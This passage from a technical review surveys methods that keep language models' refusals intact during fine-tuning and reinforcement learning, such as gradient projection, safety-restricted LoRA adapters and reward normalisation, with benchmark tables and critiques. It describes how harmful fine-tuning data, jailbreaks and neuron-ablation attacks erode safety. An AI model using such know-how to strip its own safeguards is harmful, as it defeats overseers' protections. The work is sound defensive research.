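Sun and colleagues used OGPSA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples. At regular intervals, OGPSA computes one gradient on 200 examples of helpful answers and another on 200 examples about truthfulness. It then removes any component along these two directions from every safety gradient. Unlike SafeGrad and SPF, it does this whether the gradients conflict or agree, so it also discards components that would have improved the model's abilities.

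The table compares this with ordinary safety training and with adding 10,000 general examples to the safety data. StrongReject and WildChat test safety, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Model and test | Before | Safety training | With OGPSA | With general examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, StrongReject | 56.6 | 97.3 | 94.8 | 71.4 |
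| Llama, WildChat | 15.8 | 50.0 | 47.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama, IFEval | 67.3 | 57.1 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| Llama, SimpleQA | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Qwen, StrongReject | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 | 70.4 |
| Qwen, WildChat | 16.0 | 64.2 | 57.6 | 26.6 |
| Qwen, IFEval | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 | 53.4 |
| Qwen, SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

OGPSA lost a little safety on both tests, as expected when ability is the protected objective, but kept far more than the mixture did. It recovered about four fifths of Qwen's loss on IFEval but only a third of Llama's. The mixture used one fixed proportion of general data, which evidently diluted the safety training too much, so the comparison is weak evidence of how OGPSA would perform against a mixture with a well-chosen proportion.

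The method can also be used to test how quickly a protected direction goes out of date. Sun and colleagues applied a version of it while training Qwen on pairs of better and worse answers. Without projection, the model scored 1.57% on SimpleQA. When they computed the two directions only once, before training, it scored 1.50%, so the projection gave no protection on this test. Recomputing the directions every five steps raised the score to 3.35%, close to the original 3.33%. The fixed directions did preserve general knowledge on MMLU, so some abilities are more sensitive to stale estimates than others.

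*NeuronGuard* aims instead to make safety survive both jailbreaks and attacks that switch off neurons in the finished model. Its safety loss trains the model to refuse even when the neurons that best indicate a harmful request are switched off, so other neurons have to take over their role. A simple classifier in each layer identifies the neurons to switch off, and the trainer refits it periodically to find the ones that have taken over.

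The paper reports near-zero attack success across three language models and six kinds of attack, with task accuracy preserved. These results are for the whole system and don't isolate the effect of the projection. The robustness more likely comes from the demanding safety loss than from the randomised projection, because the projection sometimes favours the task over safety and its stated purpose is to preserve usefulness.

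### ASCENT and the effect of repeated safety training

Methods such as SafeGrad use safety data throughout training, and this alone might explain why they outperform defences that use such data once. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) included controls for this possibility in *ASCENT*. They also tested their method on two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, as well as two of the usual size.

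ASCENT estimates a safety gradient without using written refusals. The model answers 50 harmful requests, and a second model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, rates how safe the answers are. Qi and colleagues approximate the gradient of this rating with respect to the first model's weights and keep the 32 strongest directions in each weight matrix.

Each cycle starts with a calibration step, which moves the matrix a fixed distance towards greater safety. Qi and colleagues prove that this step gives the largest first-order improvement of any rank-32 change of the same size. The model then trains on the task for 16 steps, and the cycle repeats. A run has 80 task steps, or about five cycles.

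The second is a filter on the task update. For each direction, the method measures the update's component c, which is negative if it reduces safety. Positive components stay as they are, and negative ones shrink to

c / (1 + λw²)

Here w is the direction's strength relative to the others, scaled so that the 32 values of w² add up to 1, and λ is 1 in the experiments. Full projection would set the negative components to zero, while this filter shrinks them. It halves a negative component if its direction has all the strength, and reduces it by only 3% if all 32 directions are equally strong.

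Models trained with ASCENT had a lower attack success rate than the original model in all 16 combinations of model and task. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 24.0% to 9.5% after training on mathematics. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave similar figures.

The two controls were tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with four tasks for each model. Both controls use the same harmful requests, judge, schedule and calibration step size as ASCENT, but neither filters the task updates. One calibrates with the full safety gradient, and the other with the same 32 directions as ASCENT. The table averages results over the eight combinations of model and task.

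| Training | Attack success rate | Reduction from ordinary fine-tuning | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.2% | – | – |
| Calibration with the full gradient | 16.7% | 15.5 points | −12.7 points |
| Calibration with 32 directions | 18.6% | 13.6 points | −6.6 points |
| ASCENT | 7.8% | 24.4 points | +0.9 points |

The 24.4-point reduction is measured against ordinary fine-tuning, which had made the models less safe. The reduction is 17.0 points against the original models, and 8.9 and 10.9 points against the two controls. Repeated safety supervision without the filter achieved more than half of the 24.4-point reduction but greatly lowered task performance. Qi and colleagues are right that access to the safety data does not explain the whole result.

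It is less clear why the average task score was 7.5 points higher with ASCENT than with the second control. The two differ only in the filter, which can only weaken parts of the task update that ordinary task training keeps in full. To first order, the filter should therefore reduce task performance or, at best, leave it unchanged. Qi and colleagues credit the filter with preserving useful task updates, but the control preserves them too. Perhaps unfiltered training uses many of its steps to undo the calibration, in ways that also disturb the task, but the paper doesn't test this.

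In ablations that removed the filter, a single calibration before ordinary task training lowered the attack success rate by 13.4 points on average. Repeating the calibration throughout training barely improved on this, lowering the rate by 13.6 points, and it reduced task performance by another 3.5 points. With the filter, repetition increased the reduction in attack success rate from 20.2 to 24.4 points. The filter looks essential in these figures, even though its formula changes each update only modestly.

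The controls also omit two comparisons that matter when choosing between correction and weighting. Neither control mixes refusals into the task data, and neither tries a calibration size other than the one chosen for ASCENT. A smaller step might have kept much of the safety while reducing task performance less. Using the same size makes the comparison a fair test of the filter, but a developer would tune the size.

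Unlike the other projection studies, Qi and colleagues provide evidence on whether the first-order estimate predicts the actual change in safety. They moved the weights in various directions and had the answers to 100 new requests judged for safety. At the step size ASCENT uses, the correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.92 with Llama-Guard as the judge and 0.84 with GPT-4o. At twice that size, it fell to 0.77 and 0.68. The safety directions also changed slowly enough to reuse. After 16 task steps, the old and new estimates still had an average cosine of at least 0.8 in every setting, though the learning rate was very low. Reusing the directions for 24 steps instead of 16 raised the average attack success rate after mathematics training from 7.3% to 11.7%.

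### Computing costs and the choice of safety examples

All of these methods need a separate safety or ability gradient, and the extra memory and computation depend on how often they compute it and how large it is. Yi and colleagues measured memory multiplied by time for a run of 1,000 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning took 7.3 gigabyte-hours, SafeGrad with cross-entropy took 14.4, and SafeGrad with the KL loss took 27.7. Much of the increase from cross-entropy to the KL loss comes from the frozen copy of the model. With LoRA, that copy is the model with its trained correction switched off, so a more careful implementation could avoid storing the model twice, but it would still need the extra computation.

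SPF adds less computation relative to its baseline, because it computes the safety gradient from one example, while the task batch has 64. Zhang and colleagues report 1.61 GPU-hours for SPF, compared with 1.26 for ordinary fine-tuning and 1.66 for mixing in 1,000 safety examples. Protecting 100 or more directions instead of ten or twenty made training much slower and lowered accuracy in mathematics.

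OGPSA's main burden is likely to be memory. Sun and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible, but each protected direction has as many entries as the model has trained parameters. When all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model are trained, two directions stored at two bytes per entry take up 32 gigabytes. Qi and colleagues report no compute or memory requirements for ASCENT, which has to generate answers and pass gradients through an 8-billion-parameter judge at every calibration.

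The choice of examples determines what the protection covers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their general refusal with one about a specific kind of harm, attack success fell to near zero for that kind but not always for others. Three different general refusals and a batch of 64 varied ones all worked about equally well. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern for ability. Qwen's SimpleQA score was 1.94% when they protected only the helpfulness gradient and 3.17% when they protected only the truthfulness gradient.

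SafeGrad's results may overstate its effectiveness, because its safety examples, the harmful examples in the user data and the test requests all come from the same collection, BeaverTails. The safety gradient therefore covers the same kinds of harm that the user data teach. ASCENT had a harder test, since its safety gradient and its test requests came from different benchmarks and different judges scored them. The tests of SafeGrad, SPF, OGPSA and ASCENT all score answers to text prompts, so they give no direct evidence about agents.

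## Experiments with low-rank updates meant to preserve safety

SafeGrad and SPF correct the gradient before each training step. Other methods instead restrict ΔW, the total change to a layer's original weights W by the end of training. In LoRA, ΔW = BA, where the trained matrices B and A together form an adapter.

Restricting ΔW avoids the conflicts that AdamW can bring back after a gradient projection. If a layer uses W + CBA, where C is a fixed matrix, every value of B and A obeys the restriction, however long training lasts. But a fixed restriction can become outdated as the model's weights change, and it protects safety only if its designers chose the right directions. Some groups take these directions from the difference between two models, and others from a model's activations (the internal values it computes) on harmful prompts.

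### Directions from the difference between two models

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, introduced an early method of this kind. It needs no safety data and no extra training. For each layer, it subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version, such as the base and chat versions of Llama-2. The result is the alignment matrix V. After ordinary LoRA training, the method projects the finished update:

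V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

ΔW_new = ĈΔW

It does this only in layers where the cosine similarity between the original and projected updates is below a threshold, so that the other layers keep what they learned about the task.

If V is square and has full rank, the formula makes Ĉ the identity matrix, which changes nothing. If V has lower rank, the inverse in the formula does not exist. Yet the exact version restored most of the safety in one test, so the matrices Hsu and colleagues computed cannot have been the identity. The team mostly uses a faster substitute, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, where ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.

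The substitute multiplies the update along each output direction by σ²/‖V‖_F, where σ is V's strength in that direction, so it is not a projection. If V is square, the average factor equals the root-mean-square size of V's entries. When that size is 0.001, the substitute shrinks the update to almost nothing, except perhaps along V's strongest directions.

The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat fit this explanation. The "safety examples" column gives results for LoRA training with ten safety examples mixed in. Quality is a GPT-4 rating from 1 to 10, except for summaries, where it measures word overlap with reference summaries.

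| Training data and measure | Original | LoRA | Safety examples | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples, attack success | 3.0% | 95.8% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, quality | 6.31 | 4.54 | 5.74 | 6.34 |
| 1,000 summaries and 100 harmful examples, attack success | 3.0% | 45.5% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 summaries and 100 harmful examples, quality | 34.0% | 50.7% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
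| 50,098 general instructions, attack success | 3.0% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 6.7% |
| 50,098 general instructions, quality | 6.31 | 5.06 | 5.64 | 5.62 |

After fine-tuning on purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues projected every layer, which left the model almost indistinguishable from the original, as deleting the adapter would have done. After fine-tuning on summaries, they projected only seven layers, about 11% of the total, and the model kept nearly all of its gain on the task. Setting the adapter to zero in those seven layers would test whether the alignment matrix does more than identify which layers to reset.

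Adding ten safety examples to the fine-tuning data worked about as well as Safe LoRA on the two small datasets. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it worked slightly better on summaries, with an attack success rate of 8.5%, compared with 10.3% for Safe LoRA. It failed on the largest dataset, where ten examples among 50,000 have almost no weight in the training loss. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well a mixture would work if the safety data had a well-chosen weight.

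Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use the same difference between models during training. They penalise movement away from the alignment direction d:

L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖², where C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

AsFT uses scalarisation with a fixed weight λ and a safety loss that requires no safety examples. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, AsFT lowered the harmful score for any λ between 0.1 and 10, and accuracy dropped only when λ was above 10. A fixed weight can therefore work over a wide range of values if the safety loss suits the task.

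The table compares methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The news task is to sort articles by topic, and its figures are averages over datasets with 0% to 20% harmful examples. The mathematics data contain 10% harmful examples.

| Method | News, harmful score | News, accuracy | Mathematics, harmful score | Mathematics, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.5% | 83.3% | 56.0% | 23.8% |
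| Safety examples mixed in | 16.2% | 83.9% | 17.6% | 19.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 6.8% | 81.0% | 36.0% | 23.6% |
| AsFT | 4.1% | 83.8% | 14.4% | 26.0% |

Yang and colleagues explain these results by a "narrow safety basin", a region of parameter space where a model stays safe if its weights move in the alignment direction but quickly becomes unsafe if they move in a harmful direction. They shifted the weights of three models in both directions. Llama-2's weights could move 13 times as far in the alignment direction as in the harmful one before safety failed. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2.

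Their other evidence is weaker. The cosine between the alignment direction and updates from harmful data was about 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They conclude that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular to the alignment direction. But a cosine of 0.0085 is typical of random directions in a space of about 14,000 dimensions, and a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. It is unclear how they calculated this baseline. The comparison also leaves out updates from harmless data, which may be just as close to perpendicular.

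The notation in *AsFT* allows two readings of d. If d is a square matrix of full rank for each layer, the penalty is zero, for the same reason that Safe LoRA's exact projection changes nothing. If d is one long vector, only one direction among millions is unpenalised, so AsFT penalises almost all movement away from the starting model.

The main ablation does not rule out the simpler explanation that AsFT works by limiting movement in general. When Yang and colleagues penalised movement along d instead, the harmful score stayed high for every λ. This is expected if d is a single direction, because removing it barely changes the update. Penalising the total length of ΔW would be a better control. In another variant, they penalised only harmful directions estimated from harmful data. The average harmful score was 9.0%, compared with 3.2% for AsFT and 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Since AsFT's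 broad penalty worked better than this targeted one, the simpler explanation may account for much of its benefit.

### Why AsFT and SPF seem to disagree

SPF removes the part of a conflicting task update that lies along its safety directions, whereas Safe LoRA and AsFT favour the part along an alignment direction. These rules need not contradict each other, because the two kinds of direction represent different things. A safety gradient describes how the safety loss responds to a tiny change from the current weights. An alignment direction is the difference between the weights of two trained models, which may be far apart, so it reflects everything that changed between them, such as the ability to hold a conversation.

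The rules can agree, as a model with two parameters, x and y, shows. Suppose the base model is at (0, 0), the aligned model is at (1, 0), and the safety loss is (x − 1)² + 20y². The alignment direction is then (1, 0). If task training has moved the model to (1.1, 0.1), the safety gradient there is (0.2, 4), which is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction (the cosine is 0.05). SPF would mainly block movement in y, and AsFT penalises movement in y, so both leave x almost free.

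The methods give different results if the task pulls the model back towards the base model. AsFT treats forward and backward movement along the line alike, so its penalty stays at zero from (1, 0) to (0, 0), even though the safety loss rises from 0 to 1. Safe LoRA's exact projection has the same weakness. SPF would detect a conflict as soon as x fell below 1, provided that its single safety example gave an accurate gradient.

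SPF and AsFT also differ in which updates they allow by default. SPF blocks about ten output directions per weight matrix and leaves the rest free, so it can miss a harmful direction that its safety example does not reveal. If d is one vector, AsFT penalises updates in every direction but one, so it depends much less on finding the harmful directions but may suppress useful learning.

### Restrictions based on harmful prompts

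An unaligned version of the model is not always available, and the difference between it and the aligned model reflects other skills as well as safety. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) instead calculate the restriction from the model's activations on about 300 harmful prompts and their safe responses. They chose this approach because they had evidence that LoRA disturbs these activations. They trained simple classifiers on each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat to recognise harmful prompts paired with safe responses. After LoRA training on Alpaca, the general instruction set that Hsu and colleagues also used, the classifiers' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points in every layer.

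SaLoRA adds a fixed matrix C to the output side of each adapter:

output = W′x + CBAx, where C = I − UUᵀ

W′ is W adjusted so that the model's behaviour is unchanged at the start. X_h contains the layer's inputs on the harmful prompts and their safe responses, so WX_h contains the layer's original outputs. The columns of U are the 32 main directions of WX_h, and C prevents the adapter from adding anything along them, whatever the input. This resembles SPF's output-side projection, but SaLoRA derives its directions from activations, calculates them once and applies the projection to the weights instead of the gradients.

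Li and colleagues trained four models on Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to held-out harmful prompts from AdvBench, which also supplied the prompts for C.

| Model | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0 | 15.7 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 31.7 |

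After training with SaLoRA, the classifiers were about as accurate as on the original model, so the restriction preserved the activations it targets. But it also made the task harder to learn. With LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA scored lower than LoRA on eight tests of common-sense reasoning. Li and colleagues more than made up for this by choosing starting values for B and A based on the task data, which raised average accuracy to 62.9%, compared with 59.2% for LoRA.

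*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) restricts the input side of the low-rank update. Its method, GuardSpace, collects each layer's inputs X on 520 harmful prompts and builds a projector P onto the null space of XXᵀ, the directions in which its eigenvalue is zero. The layer then computes (W′ + BAP)x, where BA is the adapter. Because PX = 0, the adapter contributes nothing for the sampled inputs.

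If every adapted layer has such a projector, the first adapted layer gives the same output as before on the sampled prompts, so the next receives the same input, and so on through the model. The model's response to those prompts therefore cannot change, however large B and A become. This guarantee is much stronger than first-order protection, but it covers only the sampled inputs and others that lie in the same space.

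In practice, the guarantee must be approximate. With only ten tokens each, the 520 prompts would still give a 4,096-dimensional layer 5,200 inputs, and usually no eigenvalue would be exactly zero. In that case, P would be zero and the adapter could not learn. Since the adapters do learn, the implementation presumably treats small eigenvalues as zero.

GuardSpace also tries to separate safety-relevant weights from the rest. It decomposes each weight matrix according to how strongly its components respond to harmful prompts, freezes the strongest, and starts the adapter from the 128 weakest. The ablation on mathematics, with 10% harmful data, shows how little this adds to safety:

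| Version of GuardSpace (Llama-2-7B-Chat) | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part (ordinary LoRA) | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Special initialisation only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projector only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Freezing the supposedly safety-relevant components did almost nothing to preserve refusals, and the projector provided nearly all of the protection. The attack success rate stayed close to its minimum for eight epochs with the projector, but exceeded 20% after six or seven epochs without it.

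GuardSpace's reported advantage over AsFT, a harmful score of 3.6% against 14.4%, is less certain. The Llama-2 figures for AsFT and the other competing methods are identical to those in *AsFT*, so they appear to come from that paper rather than new runs. GuardSpace also used rank-128 adapters, while AsFT used rank 8.

The harmful score was 24.8% when P was built from 120 prompts, and it levelled off at 4% to 6% above 220 prompts. More prompts cover more kinds of harm but leave the adapter fewer directions in which to learn. The prompts that gave the lowest harmful score came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web rather than harmful requests. Testing a projector built from the same amount of harmless text would show whether the protection depends on harmful content.

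Both SaLoRA and GuardSpace protect behaviour only on inputs that resemble their samples, and neither study tests agents.

### Shrinking a finished adapter

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) also corrects an adapter after training, but it shrinks suspect parts instead of removing them. It keeps enough of the main output and input directions of the alignment matrix V to account for 95% of the matrix's squared size. Projectors onto these output directions (P_L) and input directions (P_R) are used to split each update ΔW into four blocks. The block P_LΔWP_R lies within the alignment directions on both sides, two blocks lie within them on only one side, and the fourth lies outside them on both sides.

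The method keeps the first block unchanged and multiplies each of the others by

γ = 1 / (1 + E/E_ref)

E is the block's squared size. E_ref is the squared size of the first block plus 5% of the squared size of the whole update. This is the exact solution of an optimisation problem that balances staying close to the original update against a penalty on the other three blocks.

If the first block contains 10% of the update's squared size, the two mixed blocks 20% each, and the last block 50%, then E_ref is 15%. The mixed blocks shrink to 43% of their length and the last block to 23%. The whole update shrinks to about 45% of its original length.

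Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 harmful examples. Task scores are averages on IFEval, and the attack success rate is the share of AdvBench requests that the model did not refuse.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, task | Llama-3.2-3B, attack success | Gemma-3-4B, task | Gemma-3-4B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
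| LoRA | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| SaLoRA | 81.6% | 40.6% | 85.0% | 54.6% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

The two older methods did not protect safety reliably. At its default threshold, Safe LoRA worked well on Gemma but gave no protection on Llama. SaLoRA did poorly on both models, although this test was harder than the one by Li and colleagues because the training data contained harmful examples. SaLoRA also had only 64 safety examples instead of about 300. Better settings might have helped both methods, but a developer would need safety tests to find them.

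CSULoRA's results are promising but preliminary. They come from one random seed per model, and the evaluation counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, without judging whether the other answers were harmful. There is also no ablation. The most useful one would shrink the whole adapter to the same length as CSULoRA's, without using the alignment matrix. Harmful examples made up only 5% of the data, so shrinking alone might remove the harmful behaviour before the task skill, which had more training examples.

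### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

All these methods assume, to some degree, that training can avoid the directions that matter for safety and still learn the task. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) offer some of the most direct evidence for this in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. In some full fine-tuning runs, they added 12,000 general examples to protect the models' abilities. The attack success rates are for WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts.

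| Model and training | Attack success | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Full fine-tuning with general examples | 16.25% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| LoRA | 7.80% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Full fine-tuning with general examples | 15.30% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
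| LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

LoRA reached a better balance than the mixture without needing general data. But low rank alone does not always keep safety training from damaging other skills. Llama-3.1-8B lost much of its general ability when Cai and colleagues gave it safety training with LoRA on all attention heads.

Mou and colleagues explain their result by comparing the safety update with the original weights. They take the eight strongest input directions of each, calculate all 64 inner products between the two sets, and use the largest as a measure of similarity. This measure was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA places safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the one that holds the model's existing abilities.

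The measurement supports a narrower conclusion. If the safety directions were random in a 4,096-dimensional space, the largest inner product across 200 weight matrices, with 64 inner products per matrix, would be about 0.06. LoRA's low similarity may therefore only mean that its update overlaps little with a few strong directions, as a random update would, and full fine-tuning is the case that departs from this baseline. The model's abilities also depend on far more than eight directions per matrix, and the measurement does not compare the safety update with a task update.

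In a further test, LoRA updates for finance and code were more similar to the original weights than the safety update was, and they damaged general performance more. This suggests that the similarity measure tracks interference, although three updates to one model are limited evidence.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It finds that directions that strongly influence behaviour amplify both useful and harmful behaviour, so no linear subspace controls only safety. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues cite this work as a limitation of their method and describe their alignment subspace as only a proxy, which may also contain directions unrelated to safety.

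Both findings can be true. Suppose a layer has one strong input direction, e₁, that its existing abilities mostly depend on, and a weaker direction, e₂. Safety training and mathematics training might both use e₂. The safety update would then be orthogonal to e₁, as Mou and colleagues found, but blocking e₂ would affect both safety and mathematics. The findings conflict only if safety uses directions that no useful skill needs, which the similarity measurements do not establish.

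If safety has no separate subspace, the experimental results still stand but need another explanation. The simplest one for Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA is that they reduce the total change to the weights. A model that stays close to its starting point might keep its refusals and still learn a narrow task, such as sorting news articles, because the task needs only a small change.

GuardSpace needs a different explanation, because its projector keeps the model's response to certain inputs nearly constant even if the weights move far in other directions. This can work without safety having its own subspace, as long as the model can learn the task in the remaining directions, even if the blocked ones would also have been useful. A layer with thousands of dimensions may offer many ways to learn school mathematics.

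On this account, protecting safety should reduce task performance more when the task requires broader changes. The evidence is mixed. SaLoRA needed a special initialisation to match LoRA. With CSULoRA, Llama lost 3.8 of the 9.4 points it had gained in instruction following, but Gemma lost nothing.

Researchers could test whether the choice of alignment or safety directions matters by replacing them with the same number of random ones and rescaling the update to the same length. If the model refused harmful requests just as reliably, the benefit would come from restricting the update, and a well-tuned penalty on the update's length should work equally well. If it refused much less, the chosen directions would contain information about safety, even if useful skills share them.

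## Experiments in preference training and reinforcement learning

The supervised experiments trained models on written answers. In reinforcement learning, a model instead learns from rewards for answers it produces itself, and in preference training it learns from pairs of answers in which one is rated better. Both approaches can score usefulness and safety separately, so several groups have also tried projection and multiple-gradient descent with them. Conflict is harder to interpret in this setting because training algorithms rescale rewards in ways that can look like gradient conflict, and the gradients come from the model's own randomly sampled answers.

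### How rewards become gradients

Suppose a model gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y|x) and earns the reward R(y). The policy gradient is the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the parameters:

∇E[R] = E[R(y)·∇log π(y|x)]

A step along the policy gradient makes well-rewarded responses more likely. This gradient is linear in the reward, so if R = R_task + w·R_safety, it equals the task reward's gradient plus w times the safety reward's gradient, just as a weighted loss gives a weighted sum of gradients in supervised training.

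Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, breaks this equivalence. It samples a group of attempts at each prompt and scores each attempt against the others:

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

GRPO subtracts the mean reward of a prompt's attempts, which reduces noise without changing the expected direction of the gradient. It then divides by their standard deviation, which does change the expected direction because each prompt has its own divisor. For a sum of two rewards, the squared divisor is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. The divisor is therefore larger, and the prompt's signal weaker, when the same attempts do well on both rewards. When attempts that do well on one reward tend to do badly on the other, the divisor is smaller and GRPO strengthens the signal.

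*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising each reward separately within the group and then adding the results. The scores are then rescaled over the whole batch, which keeps them in a stable range without changing their ratios. The table shows the score of the second of two attempts, before that rescaling. The first attempt gets the same score with the opposite sign.

| First attempt (task, compliance) | Second attempt (task, compliance) | Mean subtracted only | GRPO | GDPO |
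|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0.9 | 1, 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |

GRPO reinforces the second attempt equally in the first two rows, although in the second row it also complied with the rules. The third row, which is not from the paper, is worse for safety. The summed rewards are almost tied, at 0.9 and 1, yet GRPO pushes the model towards the non-compliant attempt as hard as towards the fully successful one in the second row. An exact policy gradient would push 20 times less in the third row than in the second. (The paper prints 0.71 and 1.41 where the table has 1 and 2, because it uses the sample standard deviation.)

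A developer who saw compliance fall during such training might blame gradient conflict when the cause was the scaling of the rewards. Changing the normalisation would remove that cause, so it would be a more direct remedy than gradient projection.

GDPO also departs from the exact weighted sum, because the weight it gives each reward depends on how much that reward varies within the group. If one attempt in 16 breaks a rule, it gets a compliance score of −3.9. If eight of the 16 break it, each gets −1. Rare violations therefore still receive a strong penalty, but the effective safety weight changes during training. If no attempt in the group breaks the rule, neither algorithm gets any compliance signal from that prompt.

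Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO recovers a signal when three attempts each have a total reward of 1, with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one objective and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each objective produces non-zero scores, but the two sets cancel exactly when weighted equally.

### What changing the normalisation achieved

The GDPO experiments had no safety reward. In the experiment closest to an agent's work, models learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 32.8% accuracy on a function-calling test with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

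A version of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation is closest to the exact weighted sum, but it did worst, with 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted outputs. A poor choice of weight could explain this, because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues did not report testing this explanation by giving the format reward a larger weight in this version.

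Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model first learned the easier objective, staying within the limit. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25.

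Changing the reward's definition worked better. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, but the share of over-long answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%. A developer could similarly give the task reward only to attempts that follow the rules, although these experiments did not test that.

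### Projection in simulated control

Researchers tried projection in reinforcement learning for simulated robots before they applied it to language models. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers to earn a reward while keeping a cost, such as moving too fast, below a limit. Their method, PCRPO, sets a band around the limit and chooses the update according to the current cost:

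- Above the band, it follows only the safety gradient.
- Below the band, it follows only the reward gradient.
- Inside the band, it averages the two gradients. If they conflict, it first projects each away from the other, as PCGrad does.

The band keeps the controller from switching abruptly between the two objectives each time the cost crosses the limit. It also lets the developer specify an acceptable cost, which PCGrad alone does not allow.

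PCRPO achieved higher reward and better safety than CRPO, a method that switches objectives at the safety limit, on simulated walking and standing tasks. On a hopping task, PCRPO stayed safe, while two constrained training methods, one of which adapts a multiplier on the cost, did not. No baseline used a tuned fixed weight, so the experiments do not show whether PCRPO would outperform one.

Gu and colleagues also compared projecting both gradients with projecting only the safety gradient, and found that projecting both gave better reward and safety. They attribute the one-sided rule to Yu and colleagues, but Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, projects both. Part of Gu and colleagues' theoretical argument for projecting both is that it gives a longer combined gradient. That is weak support, because a developer can change the step length through the learning rate.

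### What noise does to a measured conflict

Gu and colleagues point out that gradients estimated from a limited number of sampled attempts are noisy. The same samples determine both the gradients and the weights used to combine them, so the errors in the two are correlated and the average update is biased. To address this, they estimate the long-term value of each action more accurately before calculating the gradients.

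In language-model training, computing both gradients from the same samples can also distort the cosine between them. With two attempts at one prompt, the normalised scores are equal and opposite, so the task gradient and the safety gradient are both multiples of ∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂). Their cosine is exactly 1 if the same attempt scores higher on both rewards and exactly −1 if different attempts do, so it measures only whether the two rewards rank the attempts in the same order.

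When both gradients are calculated from the same attempts, the measured cosine between them is biased towards the correlation between the two rewards. Larger batches make the values less extreme but do not remove this bias. For example, suppose that gradients from different prompts are equally long and nearly perpendicular. If the same attempt scores higher on both rewards at 60% of prompts, and a different attempt scores higher on each reward at the other 40%, the cosine is about 0.2. Independent batches instead bias the cosine towards zero. Researchers could remove the bias from shared attempts by calculating each gradient from a separate set of attempts, but each gradient would then be noisier.

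### Rescaled multiple-gradient descent

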